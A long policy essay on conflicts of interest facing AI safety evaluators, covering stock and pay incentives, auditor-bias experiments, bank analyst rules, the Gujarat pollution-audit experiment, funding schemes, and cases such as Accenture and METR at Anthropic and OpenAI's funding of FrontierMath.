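Salary is probably the weakest financial tie between an evaluator and the commercial side of the company, because she earns the same whether or not the company launches a product that month. But she can come to depend on it, and an evaluator who took out a mortgage based on her salary will hesitate to annoy the people who can fire her.

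Bonuses vary more. If the company pays them from a pool that grows with revenue, or when teams meet their launch dates, a tester who asks for three more weeks lowers her colleagues' bonuses as well as her own. Promotion also discourages testers from asking for delays, though this is harder to spot. A promotion panel can easily see that a product shipped, but a tester whose main achievement was to delay one has to persuade the panel that the delay was worthwhile.

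Stock gives an evaluator a financial interest in a launch, because the launch can affect the share price. It also gives her a reason to stay and keep quiet, because she loses any unvested shares if she leaves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Many people with the same worries would have waited. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

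### A rough figure for a shareholding

A company can estimate how much a tester stands to lose by reporting a danger:

stake = value of her holding × expected change in the share price × chance that her finding changes the decision

Using invented figures, suppose an evaluator holds $3 million in company stock, delaying the model would lower the share price by 2 per cent, and her finding has a 30 per cent chance of causing the delay. Her expected loss from reporting the finding is $3 million × 2% × 0.3 = $18,000. If she held ten times as much stock, it would be $180,000, which is more than most people earn in a year.

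The estimate is most useful for comparing people. A junior tester with the same $3 million, whose result is one of dozens and has a 1 per cent chance of changing the decision, has a stake of $600. A chief executive with $1 billion in stock who makes the decision himself has a stake of $20 million. The first tester's stake also grows with the seriousness of her finding, so she has the most to lose from the reports that the public most needs. If she found something that might force the company to stop developing its best models, the share price could fall by 40 per cent, and her stake would be $360,000.

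A tester who owns stock also has some reason to be careful, because shareholders lose money if a dangerous model causes a disaster. This only partly offsets her conflict of interest, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company and she may have sold her shares before the disaster.

The formula leaves out loyalty, reputation and future jobs. It gives a tester without shares a stake of zero, even if she badly wants her friends' model to succeed or hopes to join their team one day. It also doesn't predict how much a given sum would sway anyone. Experiments on auditors suggest that the omitted factors are important.

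### Auditors who lean towards their client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States five invented cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company in each case had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, and the others 21 per cent. Those hired by the company also tended to value it more favourably, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

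The effect may be larger than eight percentage points in real audits, because these auditors had no real client and nobody to justify themselves to. They were probably also on their guard, since all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". But answers to hypothetical cases can't show how large the effect is in a real audit.

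In the second experiment, the researchers tested the effect of paying for accuracy. They put 112 members of the public, with an average age of 24, into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. After advising their clients, the advisers wrote down what they thought the company was really worth. Only the experimenters saw this figure, and they paid a bonus to advisers who came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers still put the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

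The advisers knew that their roles had affected them, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

Some advisers received a flat $9, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some a small payment with the chance of further business from the client. How they were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received the flat fee, and the two sides' valuations still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Meeting the client made no significant difference either. Of these advisers, 57 per cent bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25 per cent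 of the advisers were that close.

Money may still matter. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, so the second had about nine for each combination of side and pay scheme, and only a few dollars were at stake. A tester with $3 million in stock has far more to gain or lose. But the experiments do show that bias can persist without a financial incentive, so paying testers a flat cash salary may not remove their bias, since they would still work for the developer.

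*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised, often without realising it. If this account is right, threatening to punish evaluators for biased reports won't help much, because few would think the threat applied to them.

### How American banks separated analysts from bankers

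Stock analysts at investment banks have a conflict of interest much like a safety evaluator's. They tell investors which shares to buy, while the bank's investment bankers earn fees from the companies that issue those shares, so an analyst who criticises a company may lose the bankers a client. During the dot-com boom, 12 firms published biased research to win favour with such clients, writes Robert Cook, head of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), in *Time to Move On*. The court judgments of 2003 and 2004 known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement required the firms to keep their analysts and investment bankers apart. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, later wrote similar rules for the whole industry.

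FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* bars investment bankers from supervising analysts, approving their reports before publication or influencing their pay. Senior managers with no part in investment banking set the research budget. Analysts' pay can't depend on particular banking deals or on their contribution to the banking business. A committee that reports to the board and includes no bankers reviews each lead analyst's pay at least once a year and records its reasons. It must consider the quality of the analyst's research and how well the analyst's recommendations matched the shares' later performance. The bank must also forbid retaliation against analysts for unfavourable reports.

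An AI company could adopt most of this by replacing "investment banker" with "product head". The rules on shares would be harder to adopt, because testers at private AI companies routinely receive unlisted shares in the company whose models they judge. An analyst may own stock in a company she covers, but she has to disclose it and can't trade against her own latest recommendation. She also can't buy or receive shares in a company before its stock-market listing if it is in the same business as those she covers.

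The rules still allow an analyst's pay to depend partly on the bank's total investment-banking revenue, as long as her reports disclose this.

Reasonable evidence suggests that the reforms helped. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative afterwards. In an earlier version of the study, Wang, Kadan and others concluded that the rules had partly achieved their goal. But the reforms followed the collapse of the dot-com boom, when analysts had other reasons to be less optimistic, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the change the rules caused.

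The harm may also have been smaller than the scandal suggested. *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) confirms that banking conflicts made analysts too optimistic, especially in the late 1990s, but finds that the market recognised the conflicts and discounted the advice, even during the boom. Readers of AI safety reports are less able to do this. Investors could compare years of recommendations with share prices, whereas a tester's failure to spot a danger may not be discovered for years, if ever.

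In 2014, analysts at several firms still broke the rules by helping to seek business from a company planning to list its shares. Some of the firms were bound by the settlement and others only by FINRA's rules, and FINRA punished firms in both groups. Cook cites this as evidence that the settlement was no longer needed. He is defending his own organisation's rules, but the settlement's stricter terms did not prevent the misconduct.

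The main dispute now is over when analysts and bankers need a chaperone to communicate. The settlement required one, while FINRA lets firms decide when to use one. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wanted to keep the stricter requirement. But the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining terms, as it announced in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a court has approved the change. For AI companies, requiring a chaperone at every conversation would be a bad idea, because testers need to ask engineers how a model works. A chaperone makes more sense when a product head wants to discuss a result that could delay the launch.

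### Changing what evaluators earn

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in place of stock | The gain from future grants | Shares she already owns; her salary; loyalty to colleagues |
| Sales on pre-set dates | The chance to time a sale around a test result | An interest in the price until the last sale |
| Divestment (selling everything) | The whole current holding | Later grants, unless they stop too; her family's shares |
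| Bonuses unrelated to launches | The reward for a quick pass | Stock and hopes of promotion |
| Pay set outside the commercial unit | The product head's power over her income | The company's own interest in the launch |

Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is the most direct way to remove the conflict that stock creates, but the company has to decide how much to pay. If it pays only what the shares are worth on the day of the grant, evaluators give up any later rise, which may be what attracted them to a fast-growing company. If evaluation ends up paying less than building models, good researchers will build models instead. The company should therefore add something for the growth evaluators give up. It can afford to, because only evaluators and the people who decide on their findings need this arrangement, and they are a small part of its staff.

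A company that pays evaluators in cash instead of stock also needs a clear list of who counts as an evaluator. A researcher asked to move into testing for a year might refuse if she had to switch between stock and cash. One solution is to give her cash for that year, let her earlier grants vest as usual, and have a colleague who holds no stock review her most important judgements.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there may be no buyer until the company arranges a sale. A stock market listing, like the one Anthropic is preparing, would remove that obstacle. An evaluator should agree to the dates and amounts of her sales before she sees any results, and should not be able to change them. Pre-set sales are a sensible way to reduce a large holding over a year or two, but she would still have a conflict of interest during that time.

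Testers' bonuses could depend on measures such as whether outsiders can reproduce their results and whether any danger emerged after release that their plans should have covered. The second measure is similar to the one FINRA uses for analysts, but companies will rarely have much data for it because serious failures are uncommon. The company shouldn't pay testers for each danger they find, because that would bias them toward overstating danger instead of understating it.

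A company that isn't ready to change its stock plan can start with the last two remedies in the table, which cost little and don't require anyone to agree to sell shares.

### The argument over safety staff's shares

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity's future at 10% or more. He also acknowledges that holding Anthropic stock might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially.

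A reader asked Carlsmith why, in that case, he felt comfortable taking the stock. He replied that the conflict was real, and that a decision such as dropping out of the AI race could cost shareholders a great deal of money. But he wanted to be able to give money away, support a family, fund his own projects and choose his later work freely, and refusing the shares would make that harder. He planned to accept them for now and give them up if he changed his mind. He also pointed out that a cash salary can make people reluctant to cause trouble.

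An Anthropic employee who holds stock said in the discussion that his shares barely affected his decisions, and that he had never noticed himself thinking about them when he argued for something that would cost the company money. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The experiments support that reader, since the advisers greatly underestimated their own bias. But the employee also argued that friends, colleagues and a prestigious job distort people's views far more than shares do, and the experiments somewhat support him on this. Dealing with the shares is still worthwhile, because a company can change how it pays people much more easily than it can change who their friends and colleagues are.

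The employee had made a binding promise to give half his shares to charity. Such pledges reduce the owner's personal gain, but they don't necessarily reduce the conflict of interest. According to the same discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees donate, on up to half their stock. Suppose the tester with $3 million pledges half. She keeps $1.5 million, and her charities would receive $6 million. If the match rises and falls with the share price, and she values the charities' money as much as her own, her stake grows from $18,000 to $45,000.

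Some people think evaluators should hold stock because it makes their warnings more convincing, and inside a company this may well be true. Colleagues can't easily dismiss a tester who calls for a launch delay that will lose her money too. But this helps only after she has decided to give the warning, and it doesn't address the risk that her stake leads her to stop a test too early. If a company takes findings more seriously when the evaluator stands to lose money, the better remedy is to agree beforehand what it will do in response to each result.

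Giving up shares would change little for some people because they have other ties to the company. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, faced a similar question about his wife's shares when he moved to a policy job at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he replied that the shares were hers to decide about and carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company she helped to run, whether or not she owned part of it. This is a good argument in his case, but it supports keeping such a person out of evaluations altogether, and it doesn't apply to a tester whose only tie is her stock.

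### No shares for the lead auditor

Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor in an outside audit of an AI company hold no direct equity in that company and disclose any indirect conflict. Others on the audit may hold equity but should disclose it. Brundage and colleagues would prefer that individual auditors have no direct financial stake, but many leading experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. Former employees of private developers may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

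The distinction between direct and indirect holdings is necessary because almost anyone with a pension may own a little of a large AI developer through an index fund. A tester with $50,000 in a fund that has 2 per cent of its money in the developer holds $1,000 of its stock, which is too little to worry about. The same sum in a fund that invests only in AI companies would be more of a concern. Brundage and colleagues leave the detailed limits to later work.

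The compromise is sensible, but it relies on the lead auditor being able to check what the others do. If a virologist with $5 million in stock decides which experiments to try, the lead may not know that she left out an important one. Disclosing her shares wouldn't solve this, so someone without shares should decide when the team has run enough experiments.

Companies could apply the lead-auditor rule to their own testers. The head of evaluations, and anyone who signs a report used in a release decision, would be paid in cash and hold no company stock. The person with the final say on the evidence would then no longer lose money by reporting a danger, though the team still wouldn't be independent of the company.

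### Moves between developers, evaluators and government

An evaluator with no shares may still hope the developer will hire her. Suppose she earns $200,000 a year at a nonprofit and could earn $500,000 a year at the developer for three years. If a friendly report raised her chance of an offer by five percentage points, it would be worth $45,000 to her, two and a half times the first tester's stake. These figures are also invented, but they show why an evaluation organisation needs to ask about more than stock.

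An outside evaluation organization should handle an evaluator's job talks with a developer as a company would handle an internal evaluator's application to the product team, by requiring prompt notice and recusal. Talks with a rival developer matter too, because they could give the evaluator a reason to be too harsh. Developers can help by not approaching outside evaluators during a test or for a short time afterwards. That period should be short because a long ban would limit the careers of people who have done nothing wrong.

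Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods both for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who join a developer. OpenAI has cooling-off terms for assessors. A fixed number of months is easy to enforce but suits AI development poorly, because one model may be obsolete after six months while another remains the basis of new products for two years. For someone who helped build a model, the period should last until that model is obsolete. If her new employer can't let her work during that time, it should pay her anyway, or only people with savings will be able to change jobs.

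Where a long gap would keep out too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. A former engineer might set up the test equipment but not decide what the results mean. They admit that the lead auditor could end up leading in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. Requiring the lead to sign the findings would help, and they cite research in which signatures improved financial audits. It would also be wise to ask the lead to explain the main judgements in person, without the subcontractor in the room.

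People who change employers often keep shares in their former one. Axios reported that when Coxon left Anthropic, he still owned stock in OpenAI, where he had worked before. The stock didn't necessarily influence him, and he was warning about the whole industry. But a tester in that position could gain if her new employer delayed a model and customers went to her former employer instead. Evaluators should therefore declare holdings in every major developer, including rivals of the one they are testing.

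Staff at government institutes may see unreleased models from several developers, so an official who leaves to join one developer could take a rival's secrets along. Recruits who can't yet sell their shares in a developer are better assigned to building tests than to judging any particular model, since they might gain from a harsh report on a competitor as well as from a lenient one on that developer.

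The experiments on advisers are probably most relevant to secondments, since the advisers had just been arguing for one side and stayed biased toward it even when paid to be accurate. An engineer who has spent a year defending her product to the rest of the company may find it just as hard to be impartial. Besides keeping her off her home team's models, the company should have the head of evaluations write her performance review while she is on loan. Her home manager should settle her next pay rise before she leaves, so that he can't reward or punish her for what she finds. If a government lends one of its evaluators to a developer, it should keep paying her salary.

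Reviewing a former team's work impartially is difficult even for someone who moved permanently and has no shares, because she may have friends there or have left after a quarrel. As with an engineer who built a safeguard, the reviewers can use her knowledge without letting her judge the work. They should interview her before they write their test plan and ask which shortcuts the team took.

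## Choosing and funding external evaluators

An external evaluator whose staff own no shares in the developer and want no job there may still need its next contract. To find such conflicts, a company has to ask separately who selects the evaluator, who pays it, and what other business it has that depends on the developer. A nonprofit may refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer to invite it back. A consulting firm may earn little from an evaluation but far more from installing the developer's products for other companies.

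### Who selects, who pays, and what else is for sale

Honest evaluators can differ in how much evidence they require before they report a danger. A developer that knows their habits can choose the one that requires the most, and get a milder report without anyone lying. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating for a package of risky mortgages could ask another agency, and investors relied on ratings that no longer reflected the risk.

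Being chosen by a company can influence an evaluator even when the company doesn't pay. In the first experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors were more willing to approve a fictional company's accounts when they read that the company had hired them, even though it paid them no fee. A developer that lets donors or a common fund pay for evaluations but still chooses the evaluator may therefore remove less bias than it expects.

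Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep audits strictly apart from work such as consulting. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid evaluators from selling advice on fixing problems to the companies they evaluate. An evaluator that sold such advice would profit from finding the faults it knew how to fix, and would later have to judge its own work. Whoever found a weakness may know best how to repair it, but the evaluator can describe the weakness fully in its report and leave the repair to the developer's engineers.

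### Fees, credits and donations

Direct fees are quick to arrange, and they make the company that creates the risk pay to check it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one costs $1 million or more. Few small nonprofits could afford that. But fees create a conflict of interest even when they don't depend on the result, because the evaluator wants to be hired again.

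Capping the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one client would help a little. Rules in other fields often set the cap at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these figures suit AI, because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need seven of them to keep each below 15 per cent, and 11 to keep each below 10 per cent. It could probably find that many only by also working for smaller AI companies or doing other kinds of work.

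Developers also pay in computing credits, which let an evaluator use a model free of charge. Credits suit a test that queries the model many thousands of times, because they cover the queries and cost the developer less than cash. But an evaluator can spend them only with the company it is judging, which may be able to withdraw them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, and credits as only partly under its control. Among the 12 African evaluation projects studied, teams that designed their own tests but relied on others' infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and many of these teams were short of resources anyway. A developer can reduce the problem by making credits irrevocable and providing enough to repeat every test.

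A developer can't cut off an evaluator's donations, and donors may pay for work that no developer would commission. However, Tech Policy Press' plan for funding assessments describes charitable support as unpredictable and too small for the job. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of leading models. Donors also have their own interests. Some may owe their wealth to shares in a developer, and others may expect AI to end in catastrophe and prefer to fund people who agree. Evaluators should publish the names of their main donors and any large holdings in AI developers that they know those donors have.

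### A common fund, and a body that assigns evaluators

Under the Tech Policy Press plan, leading developers would pay into a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the evaluators. The suggested levy would be 0.05 per cent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $9.5 million for a company spending $19 billion a year and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. Even the smaller sum would pay for about nine of the deeper audits at $1 million each. The fund would also rotate evaluators so that none worked with one developer for too long.

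With a common fund, no evaluator depends on a single developer for money. But if contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can stop paying. Meta faced a similar problem when it created its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust and can't take it back, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A compulsory fund would stop companies from withdrawing their support, but an evaluator's report could still hurt every company that paid into the fund, for example if it showed that a training method they all used was dangerous.

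Kalkar and colleagues want a law that compels developers to pay for external evaluations, much as American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their drugs. Under their proposal, developers would not choose their evaluators. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans, and a committee would judge the plans' technical quality before comparing prices. A developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but it couldn't choose the replacement. The administrator would pay at agreed milestones without seeing the findings, so it couldn't reward a favourable report.

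Having a public body assign evaluators is the surest way to stop developers from looking for a lenient one. The main weakness is that this depends on the body being competent and hard to pressure. A government that wants the industry to grow could choose lenient evaluators, and one that dislikes a particular company could assign it overly strict ones. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-governmental body might be better protected from political change and limits on public salaries.

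Britain's financial regulator offers a more modest precedent. It can require a firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, but the firm always pays. An AI regulator with a small staff could use this power for disputed releases, provided it appointed the expert itself.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Much of the best evidence for changing who selects and pays auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

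The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions under a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated about one in five of the readings, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

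Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new scheme, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

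The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across pollutants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. This modest reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The re-checks were probably important, because even infrequent ones can deter cheating. Suppose engineers repeat one reading in five and always recognise a false one. An auditor who invents three readings then has a 49 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.8³), and one who invents ten has an 89 per cent chance.

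### What an AI scheme could copy

The central pool and the fixed fee would be the easiest features to copy. The fee has to cover the cost of thorough testing, because an evaluator that loses money on every extra day will stop early no matter who pays.

Random assignment is possible even though AI has few evaluators. If only two groups can judge whether a model helps with virus design, a coin toss gives each the same chance of the next job whatever it reported last time, which removes the reward for a lenient report. Random assignment doesn't make the two groups think differently, and it won't help if one of them has a conflict of interest. The draw should take place months before the release because the chosen evaluator needs time to arrange secure access.

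Re-checks would work well for tests that a program runs and scores. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model, with its settings and safeguards, so that a second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests. Re-checks would work much less well when testers invent their own attacks. A second tester may find a dangerous capability that the first missed just by being more inventive, or may miss one that the first correctly reported.

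For the same reason, AI companies shouldn't use the accuracy bonus for open-ended testing. The engineers in Gujarat had instruments that measured how much soot left a chimney. AI evaluators have no equivalent instruments, so the bonus would reward them for agreeing with each other.

An AI scheme might also lack a regulator like Gujarat's, which could order a plant to close. That power gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. An honest report on an AI model will change little if nobody outside the company can act on it.

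### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Several American proposals would license private organisations to check AI developers. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces these proposals to ideas such as Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses. Supporters argue that the licensed organisations would understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition would keep their standards up to date.

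The Institute objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to compete by being lenient. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, but developers can still choose the most lenient licensed firm. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a verifier's licence for losing its independence, but officials would first have to detect the loss. The two sources disagree about a Californian bill, SB 813. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September 2026 and describe it as a voluntary scheme for recognising verifiers, whereas the Institute describes a version that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits and says it failed.

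The Institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that sent a careless inspector would then pay for the mistake itself. Germany has a good precedent. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a brewery there and killed someone. As Tech Policy Press recounts, more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection system.

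Boilers suit insurance better than AI does because they exploded one at a time, and often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. An insurer also has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it covers. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion, and a disaster costing $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year, while society expects to lose $1 billion. The insurer could reasonably spend up to $10 million on preventing the disaster, which is far too little from the public's point of view.

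Insurance is therefore more promising for frequent, limited harms, such as faulty code or leaked customer data, than for catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend a single model because so little research exists on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

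### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture as an evaluator inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture was already a close commercial partner. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest customer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

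Anthropic thinks funding for external evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but it doesn't want to wait for them. In the meantime, it plans to use several evaluators with different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Its agreement with Accenture lets Anthropic hire other evaluators and lets Accenture evaluate other developers (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic on both points). Anthropic presents Accenture's other business as an advantage, arguing that a firm that installs AI for companies and governments knows how they use it.

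That knowledge is useful, and Accenture doesn't depend on the evaluation fee. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so it would easily pass any revenue cap. But Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would make that service harder to sell. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both partnerships gives Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it also increases Accenture's interest in companies continuing to buy AI.

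On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that, to be independent, embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with leading AI companies (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture doesn't meet this condition. Anthropic's own requirements, published in October, bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Accenture probably meets the financial requirement, but it is less likely to meet the operational one, since so many of its programmers work with Claude Code.

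Anthropic could still use Faculty for tests that another evaluator can repeat, but it shouldn't rely on Faculty alone for judgements that could stop a release. Accenture should also keep the partners who manage the Anthropic account away from Faculty's evaluators and out of decisions about their pay. American banks have to separate their bankers and analysts in the same way.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is funded by donations, including about $17 million that it announced in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. It accepts nothing from developers except access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research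 and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Some of METR's everyday work would therefore become more expensive if developers stopped cooperating.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This answers only part of the criticism, because an investor or an ordinary employee can own valuable shares without being an executive. METR could answer the rest by publishing its donors' holdings and any close personal ties between its evaluators and Anthropic's staff. It has at least separated its team inside Anthropic from its other work, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see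 what the team is doing.

METR has since published a finding, based on earlier work with Anthropic, that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it was a year before. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But publishing it is only weak evidence of METR's independence, because an Anthropic co-founder said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

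| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Other business with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture helps companies adopt Claude and uses it heavily |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; developers supply free use of models | No paid work |
| Compulsory fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | An administrator, advised by a committee | All developers, through fees | No advice on fixing problems |
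| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer sells the developer its cover |

Anthropic chose both Faculty and METR. METR's refusal of payment removes one conflict, but Anthropic could still decide not to renew its access.

### Evaluators that a developer might buy

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose tools let companies test AI applications for security weaknesses. The companies said that Promptfoo's main tool would remain open source. This is a safeguard, because anyone who suspects that the tool tests OpenAI's models too leniently can inspect and adapt its code. But OpenAI now employs the people who decide which attacks to add next, so customers comparing its models with a rival's should treat Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

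OpenAI has also reportedly been interested in buying Goodfire, one of the four embedded assessors it named in November. Goodfire studies how AI models work internally. A sale would turn an outside assessor into an internal team, but the conflict of interest begins earlier, when Goodfire's owners think OpenAI might make an offer.

The prospect of being bought by a developer can create a much larger conflict of interest for an evaluator than a fee does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a founder owns 20 per cent of an evaluation company, a developer might buy it for $500 million, and a favourable report raises the chance of a sale by five percentage points. The report is worth an expected $500 million × 20% × 0.05 = $5 million to her, which is several times the price of a deep audit.

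Goodfire also has a tie to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025. An investor in an evaluator may gain from a harsh report on a competitor, and might hope to learn about the competitor's models. Neither the investment nor the reported interest shows that Goodfire has judged anything unfairly.

A contract can deal with both risks. The developer and the evaluator should each promise to disclose any talks about a sale or an investment, and to hold none during the evaluation or for a year afterwards. If an offer arrives, a different evaluator should take over and repeat the work that depended on judgement. Evaluators should also tell the developer which of its rivals own shares in them. Nonprofits have an advantage because they have no shares to sell, but a developer can still hire their best people.

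### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems private so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. In December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them. No earlier model had solved even 2 per cent. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until after this announcement.

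OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the company's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

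When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10 per cent. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the released model wasn't the one tested in December, and OpenAI may have given the earlier model more computing power. But an outsider couldn't easily rule out other explanations, because the company that announced the score had also paid for the test and seen many of the answers.

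FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but evaluators can apply what Epoch learned to tests for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator should refuse any contract that hides who is paying, even for a few weeks. It should also keep some questions and answers from the developer, and any promise not to train on the rest should be in writing.

### What the evaluators' own standards require

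In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. The founders include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit that examines the inner workings of models. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets out the conditions for a credible evaluation. It requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and prohibits payment that depends on the findings. The recusal rule for shareholders that Kalkar and colleagues support also comes from AEF-1.

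AEF-1 also covers less obvious kinds of dependence. In Adan and colleagues' summary, an evaluator needs enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and must be able to put its own questions to the model. It should also control the scope, methods and presentation of the findings. Without these conditions, a developer that can't influence an evaluator's pay can still limit what the evaluator can find.

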